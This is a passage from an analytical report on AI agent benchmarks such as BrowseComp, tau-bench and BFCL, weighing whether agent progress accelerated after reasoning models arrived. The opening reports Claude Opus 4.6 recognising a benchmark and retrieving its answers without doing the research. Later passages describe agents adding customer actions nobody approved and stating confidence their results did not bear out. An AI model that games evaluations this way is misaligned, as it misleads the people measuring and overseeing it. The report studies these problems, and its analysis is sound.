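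Some agents also recognize that they are taking a test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model identified the benchmark and obtained its answers instead of finding them through research. Blocking known leak pages may not prevent this.

The effect on the score appears to have been small in that case. When Anthropic improved its detection, it found three more illegitimate solutions in its best single-agent run and counted them as failures, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. In the multi-agent run, it found 11, blocked the leaks and reran those questions. The agents solved eight of them legitimately, so that run's score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

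These corrections cover only what the first version of the detector missed, so they don't measure the total effect of leaks. They suggest that counting every tainted success as a failure can overstate that effect, because a strong agent may be able to answer the question without the leak. To change the BrowseComp trend much, leaks would have to produce dozens of undetected successes per run. One percent of the benchmark is about 13 questions, so a 5-point error would require more than 60.

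### BrowseComp-Plus and a fixed set of documents

*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gave every agent the same 100,195 documents and the same search tool so that changes to websites and search engines would not affect the results.

To build the collection, they gave o3 each BrowseComp question with its answer and asked it to find web pages supporting every clue. Fourteen university students then spent more than 400 hours checking the evidence and looking for anything missing. They kept 830 of the original 1,266 questions. They added misleading documents by splitting each question into about seven simpler searches and saving the results.

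The agents were tested with two search tools. BM25, the basic one, ranks documents by the words they share with the query. Qwen3-Embedding-8B uses a neural network to match meaning, so it can find a page about a "marine mechanic" when the query mentions a "ship's engineer". Each search returned the opening text of five documents.

| Model | Basic search | Better search | Searches per question, basic tool |
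|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% | 10.4% | 0.9 |
| Search-R1 | 3.9% | 10.4% | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 10.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | 11.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% | 28.7% | 7.4 |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 25.9 |
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 23.2 |

The comparison between GPT-4.1 and o3 is much cleaner than any in BrowseComp's launch results. OpenAI released both in April 2025, and they had the same instructions, documents and search tool, but GPT-4.1 is not a reasoning model. With basic search, o3 scored 35 points higher and searched two and a half times as often. The comparison still can't separate the effects of o3's reasoning training and its tool training, and the benchmark may favour o3 somewhat because its makers used o3 to find the evidence.

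Reasoning training can't be the whole explanation, since Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B are also reasoning models and scored far lower than o3. Reinforcement learning on search doesn't guarantee persistence either. Search-R1 had that training but made fewer than two searches per question and scored about the same as Qwen3-32B. A model that has learned to stop after one or two searches is unlikely to answer questions like the one about the museum.

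Chen and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1 all the supporting documents for each question, so it didn't need to search. Its score rose from 14.6% with basic search to 93.5%. Qwen3-32B reached 83.3%. The weaker agents could usually work out the answer once they had the right pages, so they failed mostly because they hadn't found them. This is good evidence that agents in 2025 differed mainly in how well they searched.

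Better search raised every model's score. GPT-5 gained 14 points when the search tool was changed, about as much as five months of progress at the pace of the BrowseComp records. If commercial search services improved between 2025 and 2026, some of the rise on BrowseComp came from them. From o3 to GPT-5, scores rose by similar amounts on the two benchmarks, 5.2 points on BrowseComp and 6.6 on BrowseComp-Plus with either search tool, so a change in search services probably did not cause the slow progress in mid-2025.

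In a small experiment, *CAFE* (2026) measured the effect of training more directly by testing a model on BrowseComp-Plus after each training stage. The model had 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. It scored 4.4% at first, 5.3% after training on worked examples, and 6.8% after a standard form of reinforcement learning. Replacing that last stage with the paper's own method gave 7.7%. If the two scores are independent, the 1.5-point gain from standard reinforcement learning is smaller than its 95% margin of error of about 2.3 points. A model this small may also be unable to benefit much from such training.

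BrowseComp-Plus's document collection is tiny compared with the web, and a larger collection can lower scores. When Chen and colleagues expanded the collection to almost 10 million documents, Qwen3-32B's score with the better search tool fell from 10.4% to 7.1%, and Search-R1's fell from 10.4% to 8.3%. They did not repeat this test with the strongest agents. *CORE* (2026) uses a version with more than 553 million documents but only 57 questions, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 13 points.

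Because BrowseComp-Plus uses fixed documents, researchers could also fill in the missing scores for models from 2023 and 2024 by running them with the same search tool as o3 and GPT-5, for as long as companies keep the old models available. The results would still be biased against GPT-4o and o1, which the trainers used to select questions, but models not used in that filter would give a fairer estimate of progress before the transition.

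## Tool use in conversation: tau-bench, function calling and reliability

In τ-bench, agents serve customers by following a written policy and calling database functions. The best score on the retail tasks seems to have risen faster after 2024 than before, but the benchmark has too few tasks to show that the change is real. On a later set of telecom tasks, agents went from passing about half to nearly all within months, but there are no scores from before September 2024 to compare this with. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested old and new models in the same way and found that accuracy rose much more than reliability.

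### A task from start to finish

Yao and colleagues wrote 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. In one airline task, a customer wants to change a flight on a basic economy ticket, which the airline's policy forbids. A successful attempt would go roughly like this:

1. The agent gets the airline's policy and database functions. The simulated customer gets a private instruction with an identity, a goal and preferences.
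2. The customer asks to change the flight.
3. The agent looks up the reservation. The customer can't see this step.
4. The agent explains that the policy doesn't allow the change and offers to cancel the ticket and book a new one.
5. The customer agrees. The agent calls the cancellation function and then the booking function, filling in the passenger, the bags and the payment method.
6. The customer ends the conversation, and a program compares the final database with the correct one.

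The software enforces some of the policy. If the agent tries to charge a card that isn't in the customer's profile, it gets an error message and can try again. The software doesn't check other rules, such as the free baggage allowance, which depends on the customer's membership level and cabin. The agent has to work out how many bags to charge for, and if it gets the number wrong, the booking still goes through but the task fails.

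The airline tasks depend much more on these rules than the retail tasks. When Yao and colleagues removed the policy from GPT-4o's instructions, its airline score fell from 33.2% to 10.8%, but its retail score fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%. Common sense was enough for most of the retail tasks that GPT-4o could do.

Yao and colleagues also examined 36 retail attempts in which GPT-4o was at fault. In 55% of them, it gave the customer wrong information or called a function with the wrong arguments, for example by choosing the wrong lamp from a long list. In 25% it made a decision that broke the policy, and in 19% it completed only part of a request. In 2024, giving agents a "think" function, where they could write out their reasoning, did not raise their scores. Yao and colleagues suggest that the models lacked training in that kind of reasoning. A model trained to reason might avoid many of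 these mistakes.

### Succeeding every time

A company that handles thousands of refunds needs an agent that gets the same request right every time. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. If an agent passes a task in c of n attempts, the estimate for that task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

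where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. An agent that passes a task in six of eight attempts has a pass^2 of 15/28, or 54%, on that task. Its pass^8 is zero.

An agent with a 90% chance of success on every task has a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row, since 0.9^8 = 0.43. With a 60% chance on every task, the chance of eight in a row falls to 1.7%.

GPT-4o passed 61% of the retail tasks on average, but its pass^8, the chance of passing a task in all eight attempts, was just under 25%. If it had had the same chance of success on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%, so its chance must have varied a lot between tasks. If it had always passed the same 61% of tasks and always failed the rest, its pass^8 would have been 61%. The actual figure suggests that it could do some tasks dependably and passed others partly by luck.

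Steady progress can look like acceleration when measured by pass^8, the chance that an agent succeeds in all eight attempts at a task. Suppose an agent's chance of success on every task rises from 60% to 70%, 80% and 90% over three years. Its pass^8 rises from 2% to 6%, 17% and 43%, so the yearly gains are 4, 11 and 26 points. Reports of agents suddenly becoming dependable may therefore describe steady improvement, because pass^8 rises fastest as the success rate nears 100%.

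### Retail scores since 2023

Retail scores come from three sources. Yao and colleagues tested 12 models in 2024 with a plain function-calling scaffold. *TAU-bench Retail*, a page on Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard, lists one run each for seven models released up to February 2025. AnotherWrapper's *tau-bench Retail* collects later models' scores, which probably come from the developers' own tests.

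The first two sets of scores can reasonably form one series, because GPT-4o scored 61.2% in the original test and a slightly newer version scored 62.6% on the Princeton leaderboard. AnotherWrapper's scores don't fit that series, because it lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about 81%, while Princeton measured 72.2%. The table therefore starts a new series with Claude 3.7.

| Source of scores | Models | Scores | Points per year | Log-odds per year | 95% margin, log-odds |
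|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | GPT-4 (Mar 2023) to GPT-4o (May 2024) | 56.5% to 61.2% | 4 | 0.2 | ±0.5 |
| Original test and Princeton | GPT-4o (May 2024) to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Feb 2025) | 61.2% to 72.2% | 14 | 0.6 | ±0.7 |
| AnotherWrapper | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Feb 2025) to Claude Opus 4.6 (Feb 2026) | 81% to 91.9% | 11 | 1.0 | ±0.9 |

The rate in log-odds increases with each row, which is consistent with accelerating progress. But the first and last rates differ by 0.9, with a margin of error of about 1.0, so sampling error alone could explain the difference.

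Two other problems could have exaggerated the speed-up. AnotherWrapper may mix scores from the original tasks with scores from a later, corrected version, which would make progress in the last row look faster. Yao and colleagues also rewrote unclear instructions after watching GPT-4 Turbo attempt the tasks, and they acknowledge that this could have introduced a bias. It may have helped the older GPT-4 models more than GPT-4o, which would make the first rate too low.

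The retail scores also show little sign of a jump when reasoning models arrived. On the Princeton leaderboard, o1 scored 71.3%, compared with 70.4% for GPT-4.5 and 68.7% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, neither of which is a reasoning model. With 115 tasks, the standard error of each score is about 4 points. The o1 run cost $270, more than six times as much as the Claude run. A smaller reasoning model, o3-mini, scored only 51.3%, well below GPT-4o.

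Part of the rise after GPT-4o therefore came from a model without o1-style reasoning training. In its October 2024 announcement, Anthropic reported a similar gain on tau-bench's retail tasks, from 62.6% for the previous version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 69.2% for the new one.

### Airline scores and faulty tasks

The record score on the airline tasks barely rose from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. In the original test, GPT-4 scored 33.0%, GPT-4 Turbo 32.4% and GPT-4o 35.2%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet later scored 56.0%, according to *TAU-bench Airline*, the Princeton leaderboard's page for these tasks. Its gain of 21 points over GPT-4o is slightly larger than the 95% margin of error of 19 points, but the two tests may have used different scaffolds.

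No model released in the following six months did better on the same leaderboard. The reasoning model o4-mini also scored 56%, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54%, and GPT-5 scored 48%. These are the higher of two scores for each model. The leaderboard lists most models twice, probably once for each of two scaffolds, and the scores can differ widely. For example, o3 scored 54% in one run and 20% in the other.

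Faulty tasks are a likely reason for the plateau. In 2025, Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong reference answers and ambiguous instructions. An agent that passed all 26 sound tasks and failed all the faulty ones would score 52%. The best agents scored higher, so they must have passed some of the faulty tasks. But a good agent could still lose many points for correct work, while a poor agent would have failed most of those tasks anyway. The errors therefore hide progress at the top of the range.

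Later versions corrected many tasks. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) found in *τ²-Bench* that GPT-4.1 passed 56% of the corrected airline tasks. The higher of its two scores on the Princeton leaderboard, which used the original tasks, was 36%. The scaffold and the simulated customer may also have differed, so the corrections don't necessarily explain all 20 points. Still, an analyst who combined the two series would see a large improvement even though the model was the same.

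The highest score listed in LLM Stats' *TAU-bench Airline* is 70.0%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenRouter continuously runs the corrected airline tasks with a fixed customer, step limit and grader, mainly to compare companies that host the same model. The best score in OpenRouter's runs in November 2026 was 80.0%, for GPT-5.1, which was then a year old. These tasks evidently no longer distinguish the strongest models from one another.

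The Princeton leaderboard also had a problem with leaked answers. One scaffold, the Few Shot agent, showed the model examples of solved tasks before each test. These examples included tasks from the test itself, so a model could score well by copying. The leaderboard removed all of that scaffold's results in December 2025. Older charts that include them may show a sudden rise or drop where testers switched scaffolds.

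### The simulated customer

The customer can also make an agent fail. Barres and colleagues had people review conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both the agent and the customer. The customer made errors, such as departing from its private instruction, in 40% of retail conversations and 47% of airline ones. Most of these errors were harmless, but about one conversation in eight contained an error serious enough to stop the agent from completing the task.

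If every such error made the agent fail, no agent could score much above 88% on these tasks. The estimate for retail comes from only 50 conversations, so the true limit could be several points higher or lower. A customer that follows its instructions better would raise the limit, and agents' scores would rise even if the agents didn't improve.

Testers have changed the model that plays the customer at least twice. Yao and colleagues used a 2023 version of GPT-4, Barres and colleagues used GPT-4.1, and Steel.dev reports that some scores on the official leaderboard now use GPT-5.2. τ-bench scores are therefore comparable over time only if the customer model, the tasks and the scaffold all stay the same.

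### Telecom tasks in τ²-bench

In June 2025, Barres and colleagues added 114 technical-support tasks in which the customer also has tools. A typical customer says that mobile data isn't working. The agent can see the account and switch on roaming, but only the customer can check the phone's status bar or turn off airplane mode. The agent has to ask the customer to do these things and interpret the replies. Some customers have a persona, such as a 64-year-old retired librarian who finds technical terms confusing and needs constant reassurance.

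A program built the tasks by combining faults, such as airplane mode being on or roaming being off, from 15 groups. Each fault comes with a known repair and a test of whether it worked, so the program could confirm that every task was solvable. The grader checks the final state of the phone and the account, so any sequence of steps that fixes the problem counts as a success.

GPT-4.1 passed 34% of the telecom tasks, o4-mini 42% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 49%. (The paper's results section gives a figure nearer 50% for o4-mini.) OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and o4-mini in the same week, and only o4-mini is a reasoning model. Its 8-point lead is within the margin of error, which is about 13 points for the difference between two independent scores. On BrowseComp-Plus, o3 led GPT-4.1 by 35 points, so reasoning and tool training may have helped much more with long searches than with conversations.

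Much of the difficulty came from the conversation. When Barres and colleagues gave the agent the customer's tools and let it work alone, GPT-4.1 scored 18 points higher and o4-mini 25 points higher. When they had to work with a customer, both models failed almost every task that needed more than seven actions.

These scores were out of date within two months. OpenAI reported 96.7% for GPT-5 in August 2025, and LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* now lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3% and GPT-5.4 at 98.9%. From Claude 3.7 to GPT-5, the record rose by 3.4 log-odds in less than six months, about five times the rate on OSWorld in 2025. Scores after GPT-5 are too close to 100% for further gains to be measured, because on 114 tasks the difference between one failure and two is 0.7 log-odds.

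Customer-service skill in general probably did not improve this fast. GPT-5 scored no more than 48% on the original airline tasks, though many of those tasks contained errors. The telecom tasks recombine a small set of faults, and the policy describes how to diagnose them, so an agent that learns to follow those procedures carefully can start passing most of the tasks at once. Developers can also train agents on simulated customers, as Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did in *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, which used τ²-bench as a test.

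The simulated customer probably improved too. It made serious errors in 6% of the telecom conversations that people reviewed, and an agent could hardly score 99% if the customer still made errors that often.

The telecom scores are good evidence of a large jump in mid-2025, but they can't show that progress was faster than before the transition, because every model in the first test came out in 2025.

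### Banking and voice tasks in 2026

Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, released a third version, *𝜏³-Bench*, in March 2026. It made more corrections to the retail, airline and telecom tasks, many of them from outside audits, including one by Amazon. It also added tasks at a bank whose rules are spread over 698 documents. To settle a disputed payment, the agent may have to find the right policy, freeze the card, open the dispute and issue a temporary credit, in the correct order. The agent's initial instructions don't list all the tools it needs, and some of the missing ones are mentioned in the documents.

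Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge* reports that an average banking task requires information from 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls. GPT-5.2, the best model in March, passed 25.5% of the tasks, with a pass^4 of 9.3%. GPT-5.5 later reached 37.4%, with a pass^4 of 20.6%. Pass^4 more than doubled while the ordinary pass rate rose by less than half, so much of the gain came from tasks the agent could now do repeatedly.

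Even when agents had the right documents, the best score in the first test was about 40%. On BrowseComp-Plus, by contrast, GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of the questions correctly once it had the supporting pages. The banking tasks also require agents to apply rules that interact and to avoid extra actions. Some agents failed because they added a helpful step that the customer had not approved, such as filing a fraud dispute along with a request for a new card.

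The most recent results come from Artificial Analysis, which lists Qwen3.8 Max at 51.3%, Grok 4.6 at 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5%. The rise from 37.4% to 51.3% probably overstates the improvement in agents, because Artificial Analysis runs its own tests and switched to a revised version of the banking tasks in August 2026. It has since replaced the banking tasks in its overall index with a different benchmark, so even this series may be short.

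Voice agents started later and improved quickly. Sierra's *𝜏-voice* runs the customer-service tasks as spoken calls and reports that the best score rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026. Most of the rise, 29 of the 37 points, came in a single jump with one xAI release. The best text agents scored about 85% on the same tasks.

### The Berkeley function-calling leaderboard

The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard tests a narrower skill. In its simplest tasks, the model gets a request such as "What's the temperature in Oslo in Celsius?" and a description of a weather function. It has to write a call with the right function name, city and unit, and a program checks each part. The model doesn't have to question a customer or follow a policy, and Yao and colleagues noted in 2024 that the first message contained all the information it needed.

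The leaderboard's overall score has changed meaning several times since then:

| Version | Released | Main addition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Early 2024 | Single requests, with checks on the function call |
| 2 | August 2024 | Requests and functions contributed by users |
| 3 | September 2024 | Conversations with several turns, with checks on the resulting state of the system |
| 4 | July 2025 | Web search, memory and sensitivity to prompt format |

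Suppose a model passes 90% of single requests, 40% of multi-turn conversations and 20% of tasks that need search or memory. If each version averages the skills it covers equally, the model scores 90% on the first version, 65% on the third and 50% on the fourth. A trend line through these scores would show a steep decline even though the model hasn't changed. If a new model then scored 70% on the fourth version, it would seem worse than the old model's 90% on the first, even though it beats the old model by 20 points on the same version. The real leaderboard's weights are different, but the same problem arises whenever a new version adds harder tasks.

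The release dates of the versions make it even harder to test for acceleration. The third version and o1-preview both came out in September 2024, so a break in the scores at that point could come from the new tasks, the new kind of model or both. The fourth version came out while agentic reinforcement learning was spreading. A fair comparison would track scores on one category of unchanged tasks, or run models from both periods on the same version.

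### Fifteen models under one protocol

Rabanser and colleagues did this for τ-bench with 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. Every model used the same scaffold and attempted each of the 26 sound airline tasks five times. The team also reworded requests, changed the format of the data, made tools fail at random and asked the agents how confident they were in their work. They ran similar tests on GAIA, a benchmark of practical questions for general assistants.

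Their main measure of consistency looks at how often an agent gets the same outcome on the same task. If the agent passes a share p of its attempts, the task scores

(2p − 1)².

Five successes out of five give a score of 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, because the agent's behaviour is perfectly predictable. This is the main difference from pass^k, which gives no credit for failing every time.

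With only five attempts, an agent that passes or fails at random with even odds can't get exactly half of them right, and its score on this scale averages 0.2 instead of 0. An earlier draft had a more serious error, a formula that gave zero to any task with mixed results. Readers pointed it out, and the final version corrects it.

Three other measures compare an agent's repeated attempts by the kinds of action it takes, the order of those actions, and the time and money it uses. Agents were fairly consistent in the kinds of action they chose but less so in the order. An agent might look up the customer, then the flight, then the fare rules on one attempt, and begin with the fare rules on the next. This variation makes its work harder to audit even when the result is right.

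The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness to changes in the task, and predictability, which depends on whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results. The score improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose steadily on both. On the study's dashboard, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% across agents, but overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. These figures appear to be averages of the two benchmarks.

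Part of this difference comes from the consistency measure. The weakest agent on the dashboard has an outcome consistency of 0.80 because it repeatedly fails the same tasks. Agents with accuracies between 27% and 72% score between 0.55 and 0.73, and the four most accurate agents score between 0.81 and 0.87. An agent that improves from failing nearly every task to passing half of them will often become less consistent. Consistency can therefore grow slowly even when the number of tasks users can rely on an agent to complete rises a lot.

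For example, an agent that always passes the same 30% of tasks and always fails the rest has a consistency of 1 and a pass^8 of 30%. If its successor always passes the same 80%, consistency stays at 1 but pass^8 rises to 80%. That improvement would matter to a company choosing an agent to work unsupervised, as would the study's finding that nearly all the agents were badly overconfident on τ-bench. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 gave confidence ratings that were somewhat useful for telling successes from failures.

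Other parts of reliability improved more clearly. On τ-bench, newer models broke fewer rules, such as the requirement to verify a customer's identity, although wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation. Most models handled tool failures and changes in data format well, so there was little room for improvement.

Reasoning models were generally more reliable than other models, but they were not significantly more consistent on τ-bench. The consistency comparison may have been slightly unfair to them, because Rabanser and colleagues set the other models to their least random mode, which reasoning models don't offer. Reasoning models also tend to be newer, so their advantages on other measures may come from other changes in training.

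The study is better suited to comparing accuracy with reliability than to detecting a change in the pace of progress. Only three of its models came out before September 2024, and two of those, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, were small and cheap. It omits GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest candidates for a 2024 baseline. The accuracy gain since early 2024 therefore looks larger than the gain in the best available agent. The accuracy scores are also imprecise, even after five runs, because they cover only 26 tasks.

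Reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy, but it may still be improving fast enough to matter. In *New Paper*, a post about an earlier draft that covered 14 models, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan calculated that a straight line through the reliability scores would reach 100% in about three years. They don't expect that to happen, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. That is close to the assumption behind a log-odds scale, on which agents are much further from dependable unsupervised work than the percentages suggest.

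## Correcting for benchmark turnover and release timing

Of the agent benchmarks covered so far, only WebArena has enough early scores to show how fast agents were improving before reasoning models arrived. Most of the others came out too late. Analysts usually deal with this by moving to new benchmarks as old ones become too easy, but that practice tends to make recent progress look faster than it was, as does the timing of model releases.

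### Benchmarks by launch date

The table counts the record scores published on each benchmark before September 2024.

| Benchmark | Launched | What agents do | Record scores before September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Jul 2023 | Use copies of websites | 3 (without Jace.AI) |
| WebVoyager | Jan 2024 | Use live websites | 2 |
| OSWorld | Apr 2024 | Use a desktop computer | 1 |
| τ-bench, retail | Jun 2024 | Serve simulated customers | 2 |
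| TheAgentCompany | Dec 2024 | Do office work in a simulated company | 0 |
| Online-Mind2Web | Apr 2025 | Use live websites | 0 |
| BrowseComp | Apr 2025 | Find obscure facts | 0 |
| Terminal-Bench | May 2025 | Work from a command line | 0 |
| τ²-bench, telecom | Jun 2025 | Give technical support | 0 |
| 𝜏³-Bench, banking | Mar 2026 | Apply a bank's rules | 0 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Jun 2026 | Do long desktop tasks | 0 |

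WebArena is the only benchmark in the table with the three early record scores needed to estimate, from that benchmark alone, whether the rate of improvement changed. Its record score did not start rising faster.

A wider list looks much the same. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives release dates for the benchmarks that Epoch AI tracks. Of the about ten that test agents, only three came out before September 2024: OSWorld, SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) and Cybench (hacking exercises). SWE-bench Verified and Cybench came out less than three weeks before that cutoff.

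*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) has the same gap in its data. It could test a forecasting method on past models as far back as early 2024 in science and mathematics, but only as far back as late 2025 in coding and cybersecurity, because too few older models had scores on the agentic benchmarks.

### How long benchmarks last

Ho and colleagues observe that most recent benchmarks saturate within one to two years. Older academic tests lasted somewhat longer. According to *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), the best score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, rose from 48.9% at its release in 2020 to 92.3% in 2024. The best score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 38.8% in 2023 to 79.7% by early 2025.

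Agent benchmarks vary more in how long they last. The telecom tasks in τ²-bench lasted about two months. WebVoyager lasted under two years. *Surfer 2* (2025) reports 97.1% on it with one attempt per task, and 100% when an agent needs only one success in ten attempts. The record on WebArena, the oldest benchmark in the table, is still below 80%, though faulty tasks and a strict checker may account for much of the gap to 100%.

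The broadest study is *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026). It defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are statistically similar and near the ceiling. By its index, 29 of 60 text-based benchmarks showed high or very high saturation. The share was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old, but the trend with age was not statistically significant.

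The count of 29 is rough. Akhtar and colleagues replaced the number of questions with its square root to stop very large benchmarks from dominating. A benchmark with 400 questions therefore counts as if it had 20, which makes the top models look harder to tell apart. When they used the full number instead, the ranking of benchmarks hardly changed, but only 18% of them stayed in the same saturation category.

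They found that benchmarks with more questions stayed useful for longer, while keeping the questions private made no clear difference, though only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. They also distinguish saturation from stagnation, in which the top models have similar scores well below the maximum. Scores on a stagnant benchmark can start rising again when a new kind of model arrives. The chart would then show a plateau followed by a steep rise, and part of the plateau might be due to the benchmark rather than the models.

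### Tasks kept because models failed them

Benchmark makers want their tests to last, so they look for tasks that current models fail. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends making a new benchmark hard enough that the best models score only 0.1 to 10% at first. It also reports a more extreme goal from Ofir Press, who created the coding benchmark SWE-bench. He wants questions so hard that models could become three times better and still score zero.

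Suppose a team writes 1,000 candidate tasks, and the best current model has a 50% chance of solving each one. The team runs the model once and keeps only the tasks it failed, about 500. If the team publishes that run as the model's result, the score is 0%, because every task the model solved was removed. On another run, the same model would score about 50%, and so would a second model of the same ability. A chart comparing the first model's published score with the second model's score would show a rise of about 50 percentage points, even though the two models are equally capable.

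Real tasks differ in difficulty, so filtering also makes the benchmark harder, as the team intended. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate tasks, and the model solves half of them 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. If the filter keeps only the tasks the model failed, about 50 of the easier tasks and 450 of the harder ones remain. The model would score 18% on these in a fresh run, down from 50% on all the candidates, because the remaining tasks are harder on average. It scores 0% instead of 18% only because the team reused the run that selected the tasks.

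A fresh run removes the second effect, but the model may still be at a disadvantage because the filter kept tasks that expose its particular weaknesses. Another model with the same average ability but different weaknesses would do better on the remaining tasks.

*Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) measured the disadvantage using stored results from many models. Li assembled random panels of models, kept the questions that few panel members solved, and compared each member's score with what it would have been if an outside model had taken its place.

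| Benchmark | Panel size | Cost to a panel member |
|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench (programming) | 8 models | 4.1 points |
| BigCodeBench | 96 models | 0.4 points |
| MMLU | 8 models | 6.5 points |
| MMLU | 64 models | 1.0 points |

Li also scored the BigCodeBench panel members on their answers to a reworded prompt that was not used in the filtering, and about a third of their score loss remained. Other models from the same family as panel members lost 0.7 points on average when that family made up half of an eight-model panel. These losses are small next to the score jumps discussed here. But BrowseComp's makers filtered with only three models and required all of them to fail, so the losses there may well have been larger.

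Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, found a much bigger gap in a more unusual setting, a set of 11,990 multiple-choice questions from Ukraine's examination for judges. Ovcharov removed the questions that Claude Haiku 4.5 could often answer from the options alone. On the remaining questions, with only the options shown, Haiku scored 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing, but GPT-5.6 scored 52%. Of 18 models that had taken no part in the filtering, only four did much better than chance after a correction for favouring certain answer positions, and all four were recent and strong. Agent tasks have no answer options to exploit, so the size of this gap doesn't carry over to them. But the result shows that filtering a benchmark with one model may do little to stop a better model from using shortcuts.

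Filtering therefore lowers the earliest scores and exaggerates the first jump after launch. It should have little effect on how fast scores rose among later models that nobody used for filtering.

Very hard benchmarks also hide early progress. As *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) explains, a score may barely move despite real improvement if few questions are at the difficulty where the model improved. Scores on a benchmark made only of very hard tasks will stay flat until models get close to that level, then climb steeply. Converting the scores to log-odds can't recover progress made while every model scored zero.

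### Which benchmarks people build, drop and report

*How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares progress across nine benchmarks and one real-world series. METR warns that people may build benchmarks in areas where they expect progress within months, which would bias its data towards fast-moving areas. It adds that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, so developers can easily use reinforcement learning to improve their models' performance on them.

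Only one series, the performance of Tesla's self-driving software, did not come from a benchmark. It doubled about every 20 months, while METR's measure for mathematics, science questions and software doubled every two to six months. This is one case of a very different skill, so it is only weak evidence of how large the bias might be.

Building benchmarks in areas where progress is likely would raise the measured rate of progress both before and after September 2024. It would create a false acceleration only if benchmark makers targeted those areas better over time. That could have happened in 2025, when companies were training agents on tasks that a program can check and benchmark makers needed the same kind of task.

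Retiring a benchmark early leaves out the slow gains near the top of its scale. Suppose the record on every benchmark goes from 10% to 20, 50, 80 and 90% over four years. The average gain is 20 points a year if developers report all four years, and 23 if they stop reporting at 80%. Scores would therefore seem to rise faster if developers used to keep reporting old benchmarks and later began to drop them early. Measuring gains in log-odds halves this bias but doesn't remove it.

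Developers do stop reporting some benchmarks. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no MMLU or MATH-500 scores for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5. According to the paper, a missing score doesn't prove that a benchmark is saturated, because a developer may also omit one because of cost or strategy.

The more worrying reason is that companies can strategically publish only the scores on benchmarks where their models do well, as *GardenBench* (2026) points out. This matters less for a record series, because if a new model fails to beat the record, leaving out its score doesn't change the record. Selective reporting does more harm when an analyst follows one company's successive models or averages whichever benchmarks appear in each announcement.

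Ho and colleagues tested whether selective reporting of benchmarks inflates estimates of model ability. They estimated each model's ability twice, once from nine benchmarks that at least one major laboratory had reported and once from ten that none had. The estimates from the reported benchmarks were higher by the equivalent of two to three months of progress. Random splits of the same benchmarks often produced gaps nearly as large, so the difference was not statistically significant. This suggests that selective reporting doesn't heavily distort the overall level of ability, but the test can't detect whether a laboratory reports a benchmark for one model and omits it for the next.

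A less deliberate problem is that some benchmark records lack the best old models, which makes the trend start too low and rise too steeply. METR compared two sets of scores for the AIME mathematics exam and found faster growth in the set collected from public sources, probably because that set lacked models from early 2024. Likewise, the earliest model on the leaderboard for LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, was Claude 3 Haiku, although the larger Claude 3 Opus would probably have scored much higher.

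### Release timing

A record can rise only when a company releases something. Suppose the best model inside the laboratories improves at a steady rate. If companies release a new leader once a year, the public record is on average six months behind. If they release one every seven weeks, it is less than four weeks behind. When companies switch from the first schedule to the second, a chart of the record on each day shows about five months of extra progress, even though the models inside the laboratories are improving no faster than before.

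Since early 2024, models have held the top place on the Epoch Capabilities Index for less time than GPT-4 did. Epoch AI measured GPT-4's lead at 352 days, from March 14, 2023, until Claude 3 Opus passed it on February 29, 2024. Seventeen models led between then and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each. The second-longest lead, o1's, lasted 98 days.

Epoch AI counted any increase in the index as a change of leader, even when the difference was within the margin of error. If it had required a significant difference, some of the later leads would have lasted moderately longer, but probably not nearly as long as GPT-4's. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* observes that the score gaps between successive leaders have also become smaller.

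GPT-4's long lead flattens the period before the transition, so the starting date of a trend matters a great deal. The ability estimates from Ho and colleagues, on a scale where the frontier rises by 0.55 units a year on average, make this easy to see:

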